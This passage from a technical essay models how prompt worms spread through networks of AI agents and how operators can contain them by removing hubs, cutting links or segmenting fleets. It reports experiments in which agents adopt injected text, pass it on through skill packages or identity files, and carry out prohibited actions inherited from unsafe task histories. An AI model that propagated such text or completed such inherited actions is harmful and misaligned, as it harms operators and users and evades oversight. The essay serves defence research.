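Zhang's team also let 90 infections run from agent to agent for up to five steps. On average, a step succeeded 74% of the time when agents retyped the text, 86% when they shared a web link and 96% when they recommended a skill package. If these rates held at every step, a retyped infection would complete all five steps 22% of the time and one carried by skill packages 82% of the time. A link or a package delivers the same file at every step, so an infected agent cannot spoil the text by rewording it.

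The experiments arranged the contact between agents, so these figures measure only the chance of copying and adoption once two agents meet. In a working deployment, q also depends on the chance that the recipient reads the text before someone cleans the sender. If that chance were one half in the invented company, q would be about 0.37 for retyped text and 0.48 for skill packages, giving growth factors of 1.25 and 1.62, both above the threshold.

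The worm's success rate also depends on the surrounding software. When the team adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework that scans skill packages, the worm succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for skill packages on OpenClaw with the same model. Zhang and colleagues also expect lower rates outside the laboratory, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice odd requests. All the main trials used OpenClaw's default settings, without the sandbox that blocked the worm in later tests.

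### Unsafe work that another agent began

RogueHandoff-20, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, tests adoption differently. Its 20 scenarios cover areas such as software releases, refunds and medical communication. In each, the agent's tools include one prohibited action and one safe way to finish the job. Wu's team compared three conditions, in which the agent received an ordinary task, a direct request for the prohibited action, or a history in which the work was already under way and the prohibited action was the next step. In the third condition, the new message told the agent only to continue.

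A model with weakened safeguards had written the histories. The team used a record that the agents could not alter to check whether the agent carried out the action, so talking about it did not count.

| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | After a direct harmful request | After an unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
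| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 refused most direct requests, yet it completed the same harmful actions more than half the time when they looked like unfinished work. An operator who tested it only with direct requests would overestimate its resistance. The size of the gap is uncertain because the team ran each scenario only once per condition. The five-point difference for Qwen comes from three scenarios, one of which changed in the opposite direction. Even when 20 trials produce no harm, the true rate could be as high as 13.9%.

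The team also cut some histories short. DeepSeek carried out no harmful actions when it received a quarter, half or three-quarters of the history, but carried them out 85% of the time when it received all of it, including the pending action. It timed out in 22 of the 60 trials with shortened histories and left the other 38 unresolved, rather than recognising the danger. For GLM-5.3-Flash, all six harmful outcomes with shortened histories came from the 22 trials, out of 60, in which the cut left a complete tool call at the end. The trials are few, but they suggest that models are more likely to carry out a ready-made action than to act on a partial plan.

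These percentages are not transmission probabilities either. The experiment placed the history directly in the agent's own record, where it has more authority than a neighbour's message usually would, and did not test whether the agent passed anything on. An agent could also adopt the plan and pass it on without carrying out the action. The results do show why a clean record on ordinary work is weak evidence about growth. Making agents less likely to go wrong unprompted reduces the number of outbreaks that start, but does not change K once one has started.

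### Current models and large networks

OpenAI's recent models resist many injections that worked on earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the direct injections from GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker. One class of direct attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Prompt worms, however, usually arrive indirectly, in a file, a web page or another agent's message. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones. The newer GPT-6 Sol has the same gap. OpenAI's October figures are 99.99% robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

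A failure rate of 2.87% would put the 18-agent company far below the threshold. If each infected agent had one chance to infect each neighbour, and every failure led to onward copying, the growth factor would be about 0.1. The same rate would be far too high in a large, densely connected network. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident. If a prompt worm spread on a board of that size, and every agent read one infected message from each of the others, the growth factor would be 1,199 × 0.0287, or about 34. Stopping growth would require a failure rate below 0.083%.

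Benchmark scores are also averages over a chosen set of attacks, and they depend on the attacker and the setting. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached that level by about the eighth. Some targets evidently failed after a few attempts while others resisted many, so multiplying a single-attempt failure rate by the number of contacts can give an estimate that is too high or too low.

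Better models may explain only part of the gap between these scores and AgentWorm's results. AgentWorm used different and mostly older models, but it also allowed conversations of up to eight turns and delivered some of its text through skill packages. A company may run a new model in one role and an older or cheaper one in another, in which case each pair of groups needs its own entry in K.

A company can test its own agents with a harmless instruction, such as a request to include a particular word and pass the request on. The number of tests needed depends on the network. If nine representative and independent tests on the 18-agent company's links produced no transmissions, the operator could be 95% confident that q was below the threshold of 0.30. On the board with 1,200 agents, the same confidence would take about 3,600 such tests with no transmissions. Measuring the contact rate and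 the removal rate separately would also show which is easier to change.

### AgentWorm's projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates in an SIS model to project how the worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, that it is equally likely to contact any agent, and that owners clean a fixed share of infected agents per cycle.

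If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the projected infection settles at 95% to 97% of the population, depending on the model. If they clean 50%, it settles at 37% to 58%. The 37% is for Kimi-K2.5, where each infected agent starts 5 × 0.40 = 2 new infections per cycle, so the number infected would triple each cycle without cleaning. Zhang's team converts this growth and the 50% cleaning to continuous rates of ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 2 = 0.69, which gives an infected share at equilibrium of 1 − 0.69 ÷ 1.10 = 0.37.

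They conclude from this that more frequent cleaning cannot by itself prevent a large outbreak, but their own equations do not quite support this. According to those equations, the infection would die out if owners cleaned more than 67% of infected agents per cycle when the agents run Kimi-K2.5, or more than 81% when they run Minimax-M2.5. Thousands of separate owners are unlikely to manage that, but a single company with automatic detection might.

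The result depends heavily on the five contacts per cycle, which the team assumed rather than measured. With two contacts per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned, the infection would die out among agents running Kimi-K2.5. The projection also treats each contact as a full attack, with up to three attempts on an agent with default settings, which probably makes the projected spread too fast. But it uses the stricter success rate, which leaves out silent carriers. Replacing Kimi-K2.5's 40% with the 55% of trials in which it passed on the text would raise the infected share from 37% to 48%.

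For quarantine, the most serious limitation is that every agent has the same number of contacts. If an operator removed 400 of the 40,000 agents, the others would go from 5 contacts to 4.95 on average, whichever 400 the operator chose. If instead 400 hubs had 203 contacts each and the other agents had three, the average would still be five, but the hubs would account for 41% of all contacts. Removing them would disrupt the spread far more than removing 400 other agents, and a model without hubs cannot be used to estimate how much more.

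## Choosing which agents or links to remove

Percolation theory can estimate how much more the removal of those 400 hubs would help, because it takes into account how unequally links are spread. In a large network with random wiring, an infection can keep growing only if the transmission probability q is above the threshold

q_c = k1 ÷ (k2 − k1),

where k1 is the average number of links per agent and k2 is the average of the squared number. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Percolation on complex networks*, give this threshold for tree-like networks, which have few short loops.

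An invented network shows where the formula comes from. In it, 90% of the agents have 2 links and 10%, the hubs, have 20, so the average is 3.8 links per agent. Hubs account for 2 of those 3.8, so a link chosen at random leads to a hub 53% of the time. A newly infected hub has 19 further neighbours (the infection came from the twentieth), while a newly infected ordinary agent has one. The average is 0.53 × 19 + 0.47 × 1 = 10.5 further neighbours, which equals (k2 − k1) ÷ k1. The threshold is 1 ÷ 10.5, or about 0.095. At q = 0.4, each newly infected agent infects 4.2 others on average.

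If every agent had 4 links instead, the network would have slightly more links in total. But a newly infected agent would have only three other neighbours to infect, so the growth factor at q = 0.4 would be 1.2.

The formula requires only the number of links each agent has, so it is useful when nobody knows which agents are linked to each other. However, it assumes that the links are random. For the 18-agent company at q = 0.4, the formula gives a growth factor of 1.69, whereas the next-generation matrix gives 1.35. The matrix is the better choice when the operator has a map of the links.

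### Why random removal fails

Removing a random share f of the agents multiplies the growth factor by 1 − f. In the network with hubs, the operator would need to remove about 76% of the agents to bring the growth factor from 4.2 down to 1. An operator who looked only at the average of 3.8 links would expect a growth factor of 1.5, remove 34% of the agents, and still have an infection growing 2.8-fold per generation. In the network where everyone has 4 links, removing 17% at random would be enough. Cutting random links is no better than removing random agents, because in tree-like networks the threshold is the same for both.

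Removing the hubs takes out only 10% of the agents. About half of the remaining agents' links led to hubs, so a newly infected agent now has 0.47 further neighbours on average. The outbreak therefore dies out whatever the value of q. At q = 0.4, removing four in five hubs, or 8% of all agents, is just enough to stop the outbreak.

The same calculation applies to the 40,000 OpenClaw agents if we treat their contacts as fixed links in a randomly wired network. If 400 hubs have 203 links each and every other agent has three, a newly infected agent has an average of 83 neighbours besides the one that infected it. Removing 400 agents at random lowers this average to 82, while removing the 400 hubs lowers it to 1.2.

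In the classic demonstration, *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated an SIS infection on two kinds of model network with 10,000 to a million nodes and an average of six links each. An infected node passed the infection to each neighbour at a quarter of its recovery rate. In the network where all nodes had similar numbers of links, immunising about 38% of them at random ended the infection, and targeting the best-connected nodes instead did no better.

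The other network grew by adding nodes that each linked to three existing ones, favouring those that already had many links, which produces a few very large hubs. Random immunisation slowed the infection there but did not end it, and the theory predicts that in an infinitely large network of this kind, only immunising every node would end it. Immunising the best-connected 16% of nodes was enough. That figure is extrapolated from simulations, and an approximate formula in the same paper gives about 7%, so the contrast with random immunisation is more reliable than the exact percentage.

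Random immunisation fails because k2 rises as the network grows and its largest hubs get larger, while k1 stays the same, so the threshold falls towards zero. A real network is finite and therefore always has some threshold, but in this model the threshold is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. The effect also appeared on a real map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, where immunising a random 25% of nodes cut the level of infection by less than half.

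Hubs may also explain how some early computer viruses survived for so long while infecting few machines. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, describe records from 1996 to 2000 in which some types of virus had a typical lifetime of about 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within weeks. The surviving viruses infected about one computer in a thousand, or fewer. In a network without hubs, a virus could stay that rare for that long only if its spreading rate happened to be almost exactly at the threshold. Very large hubs allow weak infections to persist at low levels without that coincidence. An operator might similarly see a prompt worm that is never common but keeps returning.

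### Finding hubs without a complete map

To target hubs, the operator needs to know how many links each agent has. A company that has mapped its deployment graph has this information, but perhaps nobody has it for a population such as the OpenClaw agents, which belong to thousands of separate owners.

In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a way round this called acquaintance immunisation. Public health workers pick people at random, ask each to name a random contact, and vaccinate that contact. Someone with 20 contacts has 20 chances of being named, so the method finds hubs without anyone counting links. In the hub-dominated networks that Cohen and colleagues studied, it lowered the share needing immunisation from nearly everyone to about 25%.

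Their formula also works for the invented network with 10% hubs. At q = 0.4, the operator would make about 33 random picks for every 100 agents. Because many picks lead to the same hubs, the operator would remove only 22 agents, including about four-fifths of the hubs.

| Method | What the operator must know | Share of agents to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Nothing about the links | 76% |
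| Acquaintance immunisation | One neighbour of each agent picked | 22% |
| Hubs first | The number of links of every agent | 8% |

Acquaintance immunisation can be improved with slightly more information. In *Immunization of Real Complex Communication Networks*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Echenique and Moreno immunised the best-connected node within a fixed distance of each node, unless a node within that distance was already immune. In SIR simulations on maps of the Internet, this approach did better than acquaintance immunisation and nearly as well as targeting all the largest hubs. On one map, at most half of the nodes it chose were ones that full targeting would have chosen. Immunising hubs close to one another is partly redundant, so spreading protection across the network can make up for missing some hubs.

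In an AI deployment, the operator can look up an agent's neighbour in the message logs. This is safer than asking the agent, which might give a false answer if it is infected. Cohen and colleagues expected people to manipulate reports about their contacts less than reports about themselves, but an attacker who controls an agent would be just as willing to falsify either.

In the 18-agent company, the neighbour of a randomly picked agent is a router 90% of the time, because each worker's only neighbour is its router. If the 16 workers share a folder, this drops to 7%, which is worse than the 11% from picking an agent at random. The method finds the agents with the most neighbours, and sharing a folder gives the workers more neighbours than the routers.

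### When the number of links misleads

An agent with few links can matter more than a hub if it joins two busy parts of the network. Suppose the 18-agent company replaces the direct link between its two routers with a relay agent that carries their messages. The relay has two links and each router has nine, but removing the relay separates the two teams, while removing a router leaves the other router, its eight workers and the relay connected.

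Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, developed a score called collective influence that picks out such agents. For an agent i with k_i links, the score at distance d is

CI(i) = (k_i − 1) × Σ (k_j − 1), summed over all agents j exactly d steps away.

At distance 1, the relay scores 1 × (8 + 8) = 16. Each router scores 8 × 1 = 8, because eight of its nine neighbours are workers with no other links. Workers score zero. The operator removes the agent with the highest score, lowers its neighbours' link counts by one, recalculates the scores, and repeats until no large connected piece remains. At distance 0, the method reduces to ranking agents by their number of links.

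Morone and Makse tested the method on a network of Twitter users. Simpler rankings, including ranking by number of links, still left 30% to 70% of the network in one connected piece after removing as many users as the method needed to break it up. They needed about 50% more removals to get the same result. One reason is that hubs on Twitter often link to one another, so removing several of them mostly cuts links within the same densely connected part of the network.

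The score requires a map of the links for several steps around each agent. Removing agents by score is meant to break up the whole network, which is more than an operator needs if q is low. The theory behind the score assumes few short loops, and Morone and Makse expect it to hold for real networks only if those networks do not have too many. If 16 agents can all read and write one folder, every three of them form a loop, so the score is a poor guide there.

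A more direct method is to remove each agent from the map in turn, recalculate the spectral radius, and see which removal lowers it most. *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links* defines the importance of an agent or link as this drop divided by the original spectral radius. In the version with the relay, at q = 0.4, removing the relay lowers the growth factor from 1.26 to 1.13, while removing a router lowers it to 1.20. The method needs the whole graph, but it can account for different transmission probabilities on different links if the operator works with K itself.

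The direction of links also matters. Tanimoto (2011), in *Epidemic spreading with immunization rate on complex networks*, shows that the threshold in a randomly wired directed network depends on the number of incoming links times the number of outgoing links, averaged over all nodes. An agent that reads from 20 others and writes to one has a product of 20, while one that reads from ten and writes to ten has a product of 100. A report agent that reads everything and writes only to human staff has a product of zero. It may be the most likely to be infected, but removing it does not slow the spread among the other agents.

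### Removing routers or cutting their links

In the original 18-agent company, the routers are the obvious targets. Removing one lowers the spectral radius by 16%, compared with 2.4% for a worker. The table shows the effects of different removals at q = 0.4. The last column adds the workers' shared folder, with the same infection probability of 0.1 as before.

| What the operator removes | Workers that still have a router | Growth factor, no folder | Growth factor, folder open |
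|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1.35 | 2.21 |
| The link between the routers | 16 | 1.13 | 2.11 |
| One router | 8 | 1.13 | 1.90 |
| Both routers | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Removing one router is not enough, because the other router and its eight workers can keep reinfecting one another. Removing both stops the spread if there is no folder, but it also ends coordination, so the company has to find another way to assign work.

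Cutting the link between the routers gives the same growth factor as removing one of them, and both teams keep working. Under SIS, the average outbreak that starts at a router falls from 63 infections to 17. Cutting the link in only one direction would give the same growth factor, because growth depends on infections that can return to where they started, and an infection that crossed to the other team could not come back. It could still infect that team.

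With the folder open, removing both routers leaves the growth factor at 1.5. The 16 workers are then equally well connected, so it makes no difference which ones the operator removes next, but at least six would have to go to bring the growth factor below 1. Closing the folder without removing any agents would lower the growth factor to 1.35. A ranking of agents alone would miss this option, so the list of candidates for removal should include links and shared stores.

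The table also shows why the operator has to consider removals together. Without the folder, removing the first router lowers the growth factor by 0.22, and removing the other one lowers it by a further 1.13. *Immunization of networks with community structure* (2009) describes a procedure that recalculates every node's importance after each removal. This keeps the ranking current, but the procedure still considers one removal at a time and may miss a pair that works well only in combination. *Approximating Spectral Impact of Structural Perturbations in Large Networks* (2010) extends the calculation to any set of links at once. With 18 agents, the operator can try every pair.

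Calculations from a map treat links of the same kind as equally dangerous unless the operator supplies better figures, but tests on agents suggest that such links differ a lot. *MESA* (2026) ranked the links of a multi-agent customer-service workflow by how often attacks entering through each one succeeded. The top 20% of links accounted for 59% of the successes. This supports protecting a few links first, but the ranking measures how often attacks succeed when they enter through a link, not how readily that link would carry a prompt worm from one infected agent to the next.

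### Protecting a hub and removing it during an outbreak

The classical results assume that the chosen nodes are immune before the infection arrives. A vaccinated person goes on working and seeing friends, and the equivalent for an agent is to keep running with a better filter, a more resistant model, or a person who approves its messages. *MAS-Shield* (2025) takes this approach, using the network's structure to pick out pivotal agents for closer checking, because checking every message at every step can take more computation than the task itself.

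Removing an agent during an outbreak stops its work, and the agent may already have passed the infection on. Hubs tend to catch an infection early and spread it widely because they have many links. In the invented network with 10% hubs, 53% of the links from a randomly infected neighbour lead to hubs, and many hubs could therefore be infected by the time anyone notices.

Suppose an infection in the 18-agent company starts with a worker, and q is 0.4. If that worker's router is fully protected, the outbreak ends with one infected agent. Otherwise, the SIR model gives an average of 3.2 infected agents. An infected router that has written to its team has infected an average of 2.8 of the other seven workers, and removing the router cannot undo those infections. Removal can only stop the workers from reinfecting the router and, if the router has not yet written to the other router, protect the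 other team. In that case, cutting the link between the routers would protect the other team just as well, preventing an average of 1.7 further infections.

During an outbreak, an operator needs to know which agents are already infected, as well as which have the most links. *G-Safeguard* (2025), for example, cuts the outgoing links of any agent its detector flags, regardless of the agent's position in the network.

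Protection in advance rarely works every time, and Tanimoto's formula covers this case. In the network with 10% hubs, a filter on every hub has to block about 80% of otherwise successful infections to stop an outbreak from growing. If it blocks only 70%, the growth factor is still 1.4. Larger hubs need better filters. If 1% of the agents had 200 links each and the rest had 2, the filter would have to block 98%. Tanimoto finds that, in the limit of ever larger hubs, targeted immunisation works only if it is perfect. Switching off a hub comes closer to perfect protection than a filter does, provided the operator has closed all of the hub's paths.

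### Tests on language-model agents

Few experiments test these strategies on language-model agents. In *TopoSHIELD*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that changes the network while the agents are working. It uses a graph neural network, a model that learns from the structure of a network, to track how the agents' interactions change over time. The system then scores each agent's risk and how readily each link transmits an attack. It uses these scores to cut high-risk links and isolate groups of compromised agents.

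With agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cutting links and isolating groups together lowered toxicity by 58% while the agents kept a success rate above 90%. This suggests that cutting selected links can limit harm without stopping work, although the result does not separate the effects of the two measures. Toxicity describes what agents write, and a silent carrier can pass on a prompt worm in polite messages, so the 58% fall cannot be converted into a fall in q or in the growth factor.

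*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) gives the clearest evidence on hubs, although it does not involve prompt injection. The team used the naming game, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to pick the same one of two words, gaining points when they match and losing points when they don't. They asked how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a word everyone else has agreed on.

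The team simulated 10,000 agents using tables from an earlier study instead of querying a language model at every step. The tables give the probability that each of four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) picks a word, given the results of its last five interactions. A fixed share of agents always used the new word. The team then searched for the critical mass, the smallest share that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the medians.

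| Position of the stubborn agents | Network with large hubs | Network with more equal links |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

In the network with large hubs, an attacker who controlled the hubs needed about a sixth as many agents as one who controlled random agents. This advantage shrank when links were more evenly spread among agents, as we would expect from percolation theory. The three positions ranked in the same order for all four models and both networks. However, results varied widely around the medians. The mean critical mass for hubs was 9%, three times the median, because some words were much harder to dislodge.

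Hubs had this influence mainly because they took part in more interactions. This also makes them good spreaders of an infection, so the study supports giving them extra protection. But Passaro and colleagues put attackers in the hubs and did not test protecting or removing hubs. The stubborn agents also converted others through repeated, ordinary play, without injected instructions, and the converted agents could later change again. The 3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many hubs an operator would need to quarantine.

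The study does give a reason to be careful with projections such as AgentWorm's, which assume that any agent can contact any other. In five of the eight combinations of model and target word tested, randomly placed attackers needed a larger critical mass when every agent could meet every other than in any of the other networks tested. Tests without a realistic network could therefore make a population look safer than it is, at least against this kind of pressure.

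### Dividing a fleet into segments

An operator can divide the whole network into compartments in advance, like a ship's watertight ones, instead of choosing individual agents to remove. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a theorem about how much this helps. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, and they worry that many financial firms may come to rely on agents that fail together.

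They consider a very large fleet in which any two agents are equally likely to have a link. If each agent has c links on average, the growth factor is β = c × q. When β is above 1, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS).

With five links per agent and q = 0.4, β is 2 and S is about 80%. If the operator divides the fleet into m equal segments with no paths between them, an outbreak that starts in one place can reach at most S ÷ m of the fleet, which is 8% with ten segments.

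This cap assumes that agents have as many links inside their segment as they previously had across the whole fleet. If the operator simply cut every link between ten segments, each agent would keep about half a link on average. The growth factor would then fall to 0.2 and large outbreaks would be impossible, but most agents would have no other agent to work with. The cap therefore describes a fleet designed in segments from the start better than one that an operator splits in an emergency.

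The paper illustrates the theorem with simulations, but the theorem has not been tested on working agents. It applies to a random network without large hubs, so it doesn't help in choosing which agents to remove. It also describes the limit for very large fleets, so it would be only a rough guide for a company with 18 agents.

The cap also depends on the infection starting in a single segment. An attacker who gets into three of the ten segments could reach 24% of the fleet, and one who gets into all ten could reach the full 80%. Getting into all ten may take little effort with a prompt worm. If agents in every segment read the same public web page, one malicious prompt injected into that page can start an outbreak in each segment.

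Nagaraj and Lee point out that segmentation can also fail because agents can infect each other by two routes, through technical links such as shared login credentials and through text that one agent can put in front of another. They add the growth factors of the two routes, which assumes that an agent infected by either route can infect others by both. A fleet with a growth factor of 0.8 from technical links and 0.4 from text has a total of 1.2, so it can have a large outbreak even though either figure alone would be too low to cause one. If the operator divides only the technical links and text alone has a growth factor of 1.5, a large outbreak still reaches at least 58% of the fleet, however many segments there are.

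A firewall between two groups of machines does not stop a prompt worm if agents on both sides can read the same inbox.

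## Where infection by text departs from the epidemic model

Growth factors and hub rankings assume that the infection is identical at every step, that each contact carries an independent chance of transmission, and that one agent's resistance is unrelated to another's. They also assume that an agent can catch the infection only from an infected neighbour, and that healthy neighbours do nothing to help it recover. These assumptions suit a disease like measles better than they suit text, which can break all of them. Some of the differences make outbreaks larger than the epidemic models predict and others make them smaller, so an operator cannot correct for them with a single safety margin.

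### A message that changes as it spreads

Measles remains the same disease after ten infections, but a message may become a different one after ten agents have each retold it in their own words. In *Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic and EPFL, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues examined this using prompt worms that spread mainly by persuasion in ordinary messages. These worms are ideas and goals that make the agents adopting them pass them on.

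The team paired an infected agent with a clean one and gave each ten turns, in which they could exchange messages. It then erased the conversation and kept only the agents' files. If the clean agent's files now held text likely to make it spread the idea, it became the infected agent in a later pairing. Each round of pairings, called a hop, had a fixed number of pairings, so the share that succeeded estimates the transmission probability at that hop. A language model wrote the infectious texts and rewrote the most successful ones over several generations.

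Over ten hops, some texts kept their original idea, while others lost it but went on infecting new agents about as often as before. One text advocating AI rights became a vaguer promise that agents would take one another seriously. Another changed its subject from American dominance to the type of computer the agents were running on. Agents blended the texts with their existing instructions, and each retelling tended to move a text towards something they found easier to accept.

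An operator therefore needs one growth factor for the copying and another for the original idea. Suppose each infected agent meets two others and infects each with probability 0.6, so the copying has a growth factor of 1.2. If only 80% of new infections preserve the original idea, its growth factor is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it dies out while the copying continues to grow. The outbreak would then appear to be ending to an operator who searched only for the original message.

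Change can also make a text more infectious. When Papadopoulos's team selected for texts that survived several hops intact, it got texts that asked for exact copying. The team then ran four texts, each of which made agents perform a particular action, for 20 hops. All four were still spreading at the end. Most surviving copies of two texts were identical to the original, while the other two texts had accumulated changes. In single-hop tests with 50 pairings per version, some of the changed versions infected more agents than their originals. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the best of several versions often looks good partly by luck. The team had also erased every file except the one that carried the text, which is harsher than ordinary use.

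A growth factor just below 1 is less reassuring when the text can change as it spreads. Suppose a text has a growth factor of 0.9, and each infection has a 1% chance of producing a version with a growth factor of 1.5. The original causes ten infections on average before it dies out. The chance that a faster-spreading version arises before then and takes hold is about 5%. If the original growth factor were 0.5, the chance would be about 1%.

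AgentWorm's retyped text became less infectious as it travelled. Zhang and colleagues found that later copies were worded less authoritatively and gave vaguer instructions. Their result differs from that of the ten-hop experiment partly because the two studies defined infection differently. Zhang's team counted a step as successful only if the agent also carried out the original harmful task, whereas the ten-hop experiment counted any text that was likely to keep spreading.

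### Infected agents that rarely infect anyone

The epidemic calculation gives every infected agent in a group the same chance of passing on the infection. In the experiments with Papadopoulos's action texts, that chance depended heavily on where the agent had saved the text. Each agent had an identity file describing its character and aims. The surrounding software inserts this file into the agent's standing instructions each time the agent starts, whereas the agent sees an ordinary file only after opening it.

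| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of cases | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass the text on | Next agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Ordinary file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference between identity files and ordinary files arose before the next agent had a chance to refuse, because agents with the text in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed the instruction to spread it. When an infected agent did pass on the text, the attempt succeeded about 71% of the time from an identity file and 55% from an ordinary one.

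The average success rate across both groups is 50%, so an infection grows if each infected agent meets more than two others. If every infection were stored in an ordinary file, each infected agent would have to meet more than about six. This comparison may overstate the benefit of protecting identity files, because the agents that chose an ordinary file may already have been less convinced.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that a planted attacker's behavior poorly predicts the behavior of the agents it infects. Six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The team put an idea in one agent's standing instructions and gave that agent private messaging as its only tool. It could message all five colleagues in one layout, but only one in the other, and that colleague could message the rest. The team counted a colleague as infected only if its final notes clearly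 advocated the idea.

Adoption was much lower in the second layout because the agent in the middle often failed to infect the others. Unlike the planted agent, it had coding work to do. In the tests with pairs, agents that were busy with tasks also often failed to pass on the text. An operator who measures only how well a planted agent infects its neighbours will therefore tend to overestimate q for later steps.

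*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how unevenly infection spread in 12 simulations with 30 agents each. Of the infected agents, 53% infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. Chance alone would produce some of this unevenness. Three agents in each simulation received the infectious material at the start, so if nearly all 30 became infected, each would have infected about 0.9 others on average. With purely random variation around that average, about 41% would infect nobody and the top fifth would cause a little over half of the transmissions.

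The rest of the unevenness probably reflects differences in how many agents read each agent's messages. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their simulation, which supports protecting hubs, provided that the operator ranks agents by number of readers instead of messages sent. Uneven spread also makes an outbreak more likely to die out. If each infected agent infects 1.5 others on average, a single infection dies out 42% of the time when the number each one infects follows a Poisson distribution, and 67% of the time when it follows a geometric distribution, which is more uneven. Seeing a few infections die out is therefore weak evidence that the next one will too.

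### When another attempt is not a fresh chance

If one attempt to infect an agent succeeds with probability p, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. AgentWorm made up to three attempts on each target, so its results can test this formula. Kimi-K2.5's infection rate rose from 0.22 after one attempt to 0.40 after up to three, below the 0.53 expected if attempts were independent. Minimax-M2.5's rose from 0.62 to 0.84, below the expected 0.95.

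Part of the shortfall arises because the worm retried only if the target had not saved the text. If the target saved the text but later failed to run the harmful task or pass the text on, the trial counted as a failure and the worm did not try again. The last column adjusts for this, assuming that an agent that saves the text is equally likely to complete the later steps whichever attempt led it to save the text.

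| Model | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Expected from independent attempts | Expected if retries stop once the text is saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With this allowance, the assumption that attempts are independent fits three of the models fairly well but fits GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super badly, because those two mostly refused again after refusing once. The rates combine nine pairings of infection route and harmful task, and repeating an attempt achieves little when a model reliably resists that pairing. GLM-5 ended up infected in 90% of the trials that used skill packages but in only 39% of those that used web pages or retyped messages.

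If Kimi-K2.5's rates were the transmission probabilities in the 18-agent company, the growth factor would be 3.37 times the rate used. The single-attempt rate would give 0.74, which wrongly puts the company below the epidemic threshold of 1. The three-attempt rate would give 1.35, which the independence formula would overestimate as 1.77. It is safer to measure transmission over as many contacts as two agents would normally have before someone cleaned one of them.

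### Persuasion by several neighbours

An agent's position can also shift gradually. In the SIR and SIS models, a contact either infects an agent or has no effect. An agent that receives the same claim in successive rounds of discussion may move a little closer to accepting it each time, and opposing claims from other neighbours may pull it back.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed for human opinions. An agent's view is a set of probabilities over the possible answers, and it changes each round as follows:

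new view = γ × starting view + (1 − γ) × [α × current view + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' views].

Here γ measures how strongly an agent holds to its starting view, and α how slowly it revises its current one. Suppose a worker has γ = 0 and α = 0.5, and its only neighbour is a router that always gives the same wrong answer. The probability the worker assigns to that answer rises from 0 to 50%, then 75%, then 87.5%. If γ = 0 for every other agent, one agent that never changes its view eventually brings every agent connected to it to that view. Otherwise the group settles on a mixture.

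The team tested this by having agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one agent, the attacker, instructed to defend a wrong answer. The opinion model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' stated probabilities, depending on the language model and the set of questions. In groups of six, the attacker turned 65% of the other agents' initially correct answers into wrong ones when it was the hub through which everyone communicated. The figure was 33% when all agents could communicate with each other directly, and 24% when the attacker could reach the others only through the hub.

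The ranking agrees with the epidemic results about hubs, but adding healthy agents has a different effect. The table assumes that agents weigh all their neighbours equally and that, once views have settled, half of each agent's view comes from its neighbours.

| | 6 agents | 18 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic growth factor at q = 0.4, everyone linked | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Attacker's share of the group's final view, everyone linked | 31% | 11% |
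| Attacker's share of the group's final view, attacker at the hub | 58% | 53% |

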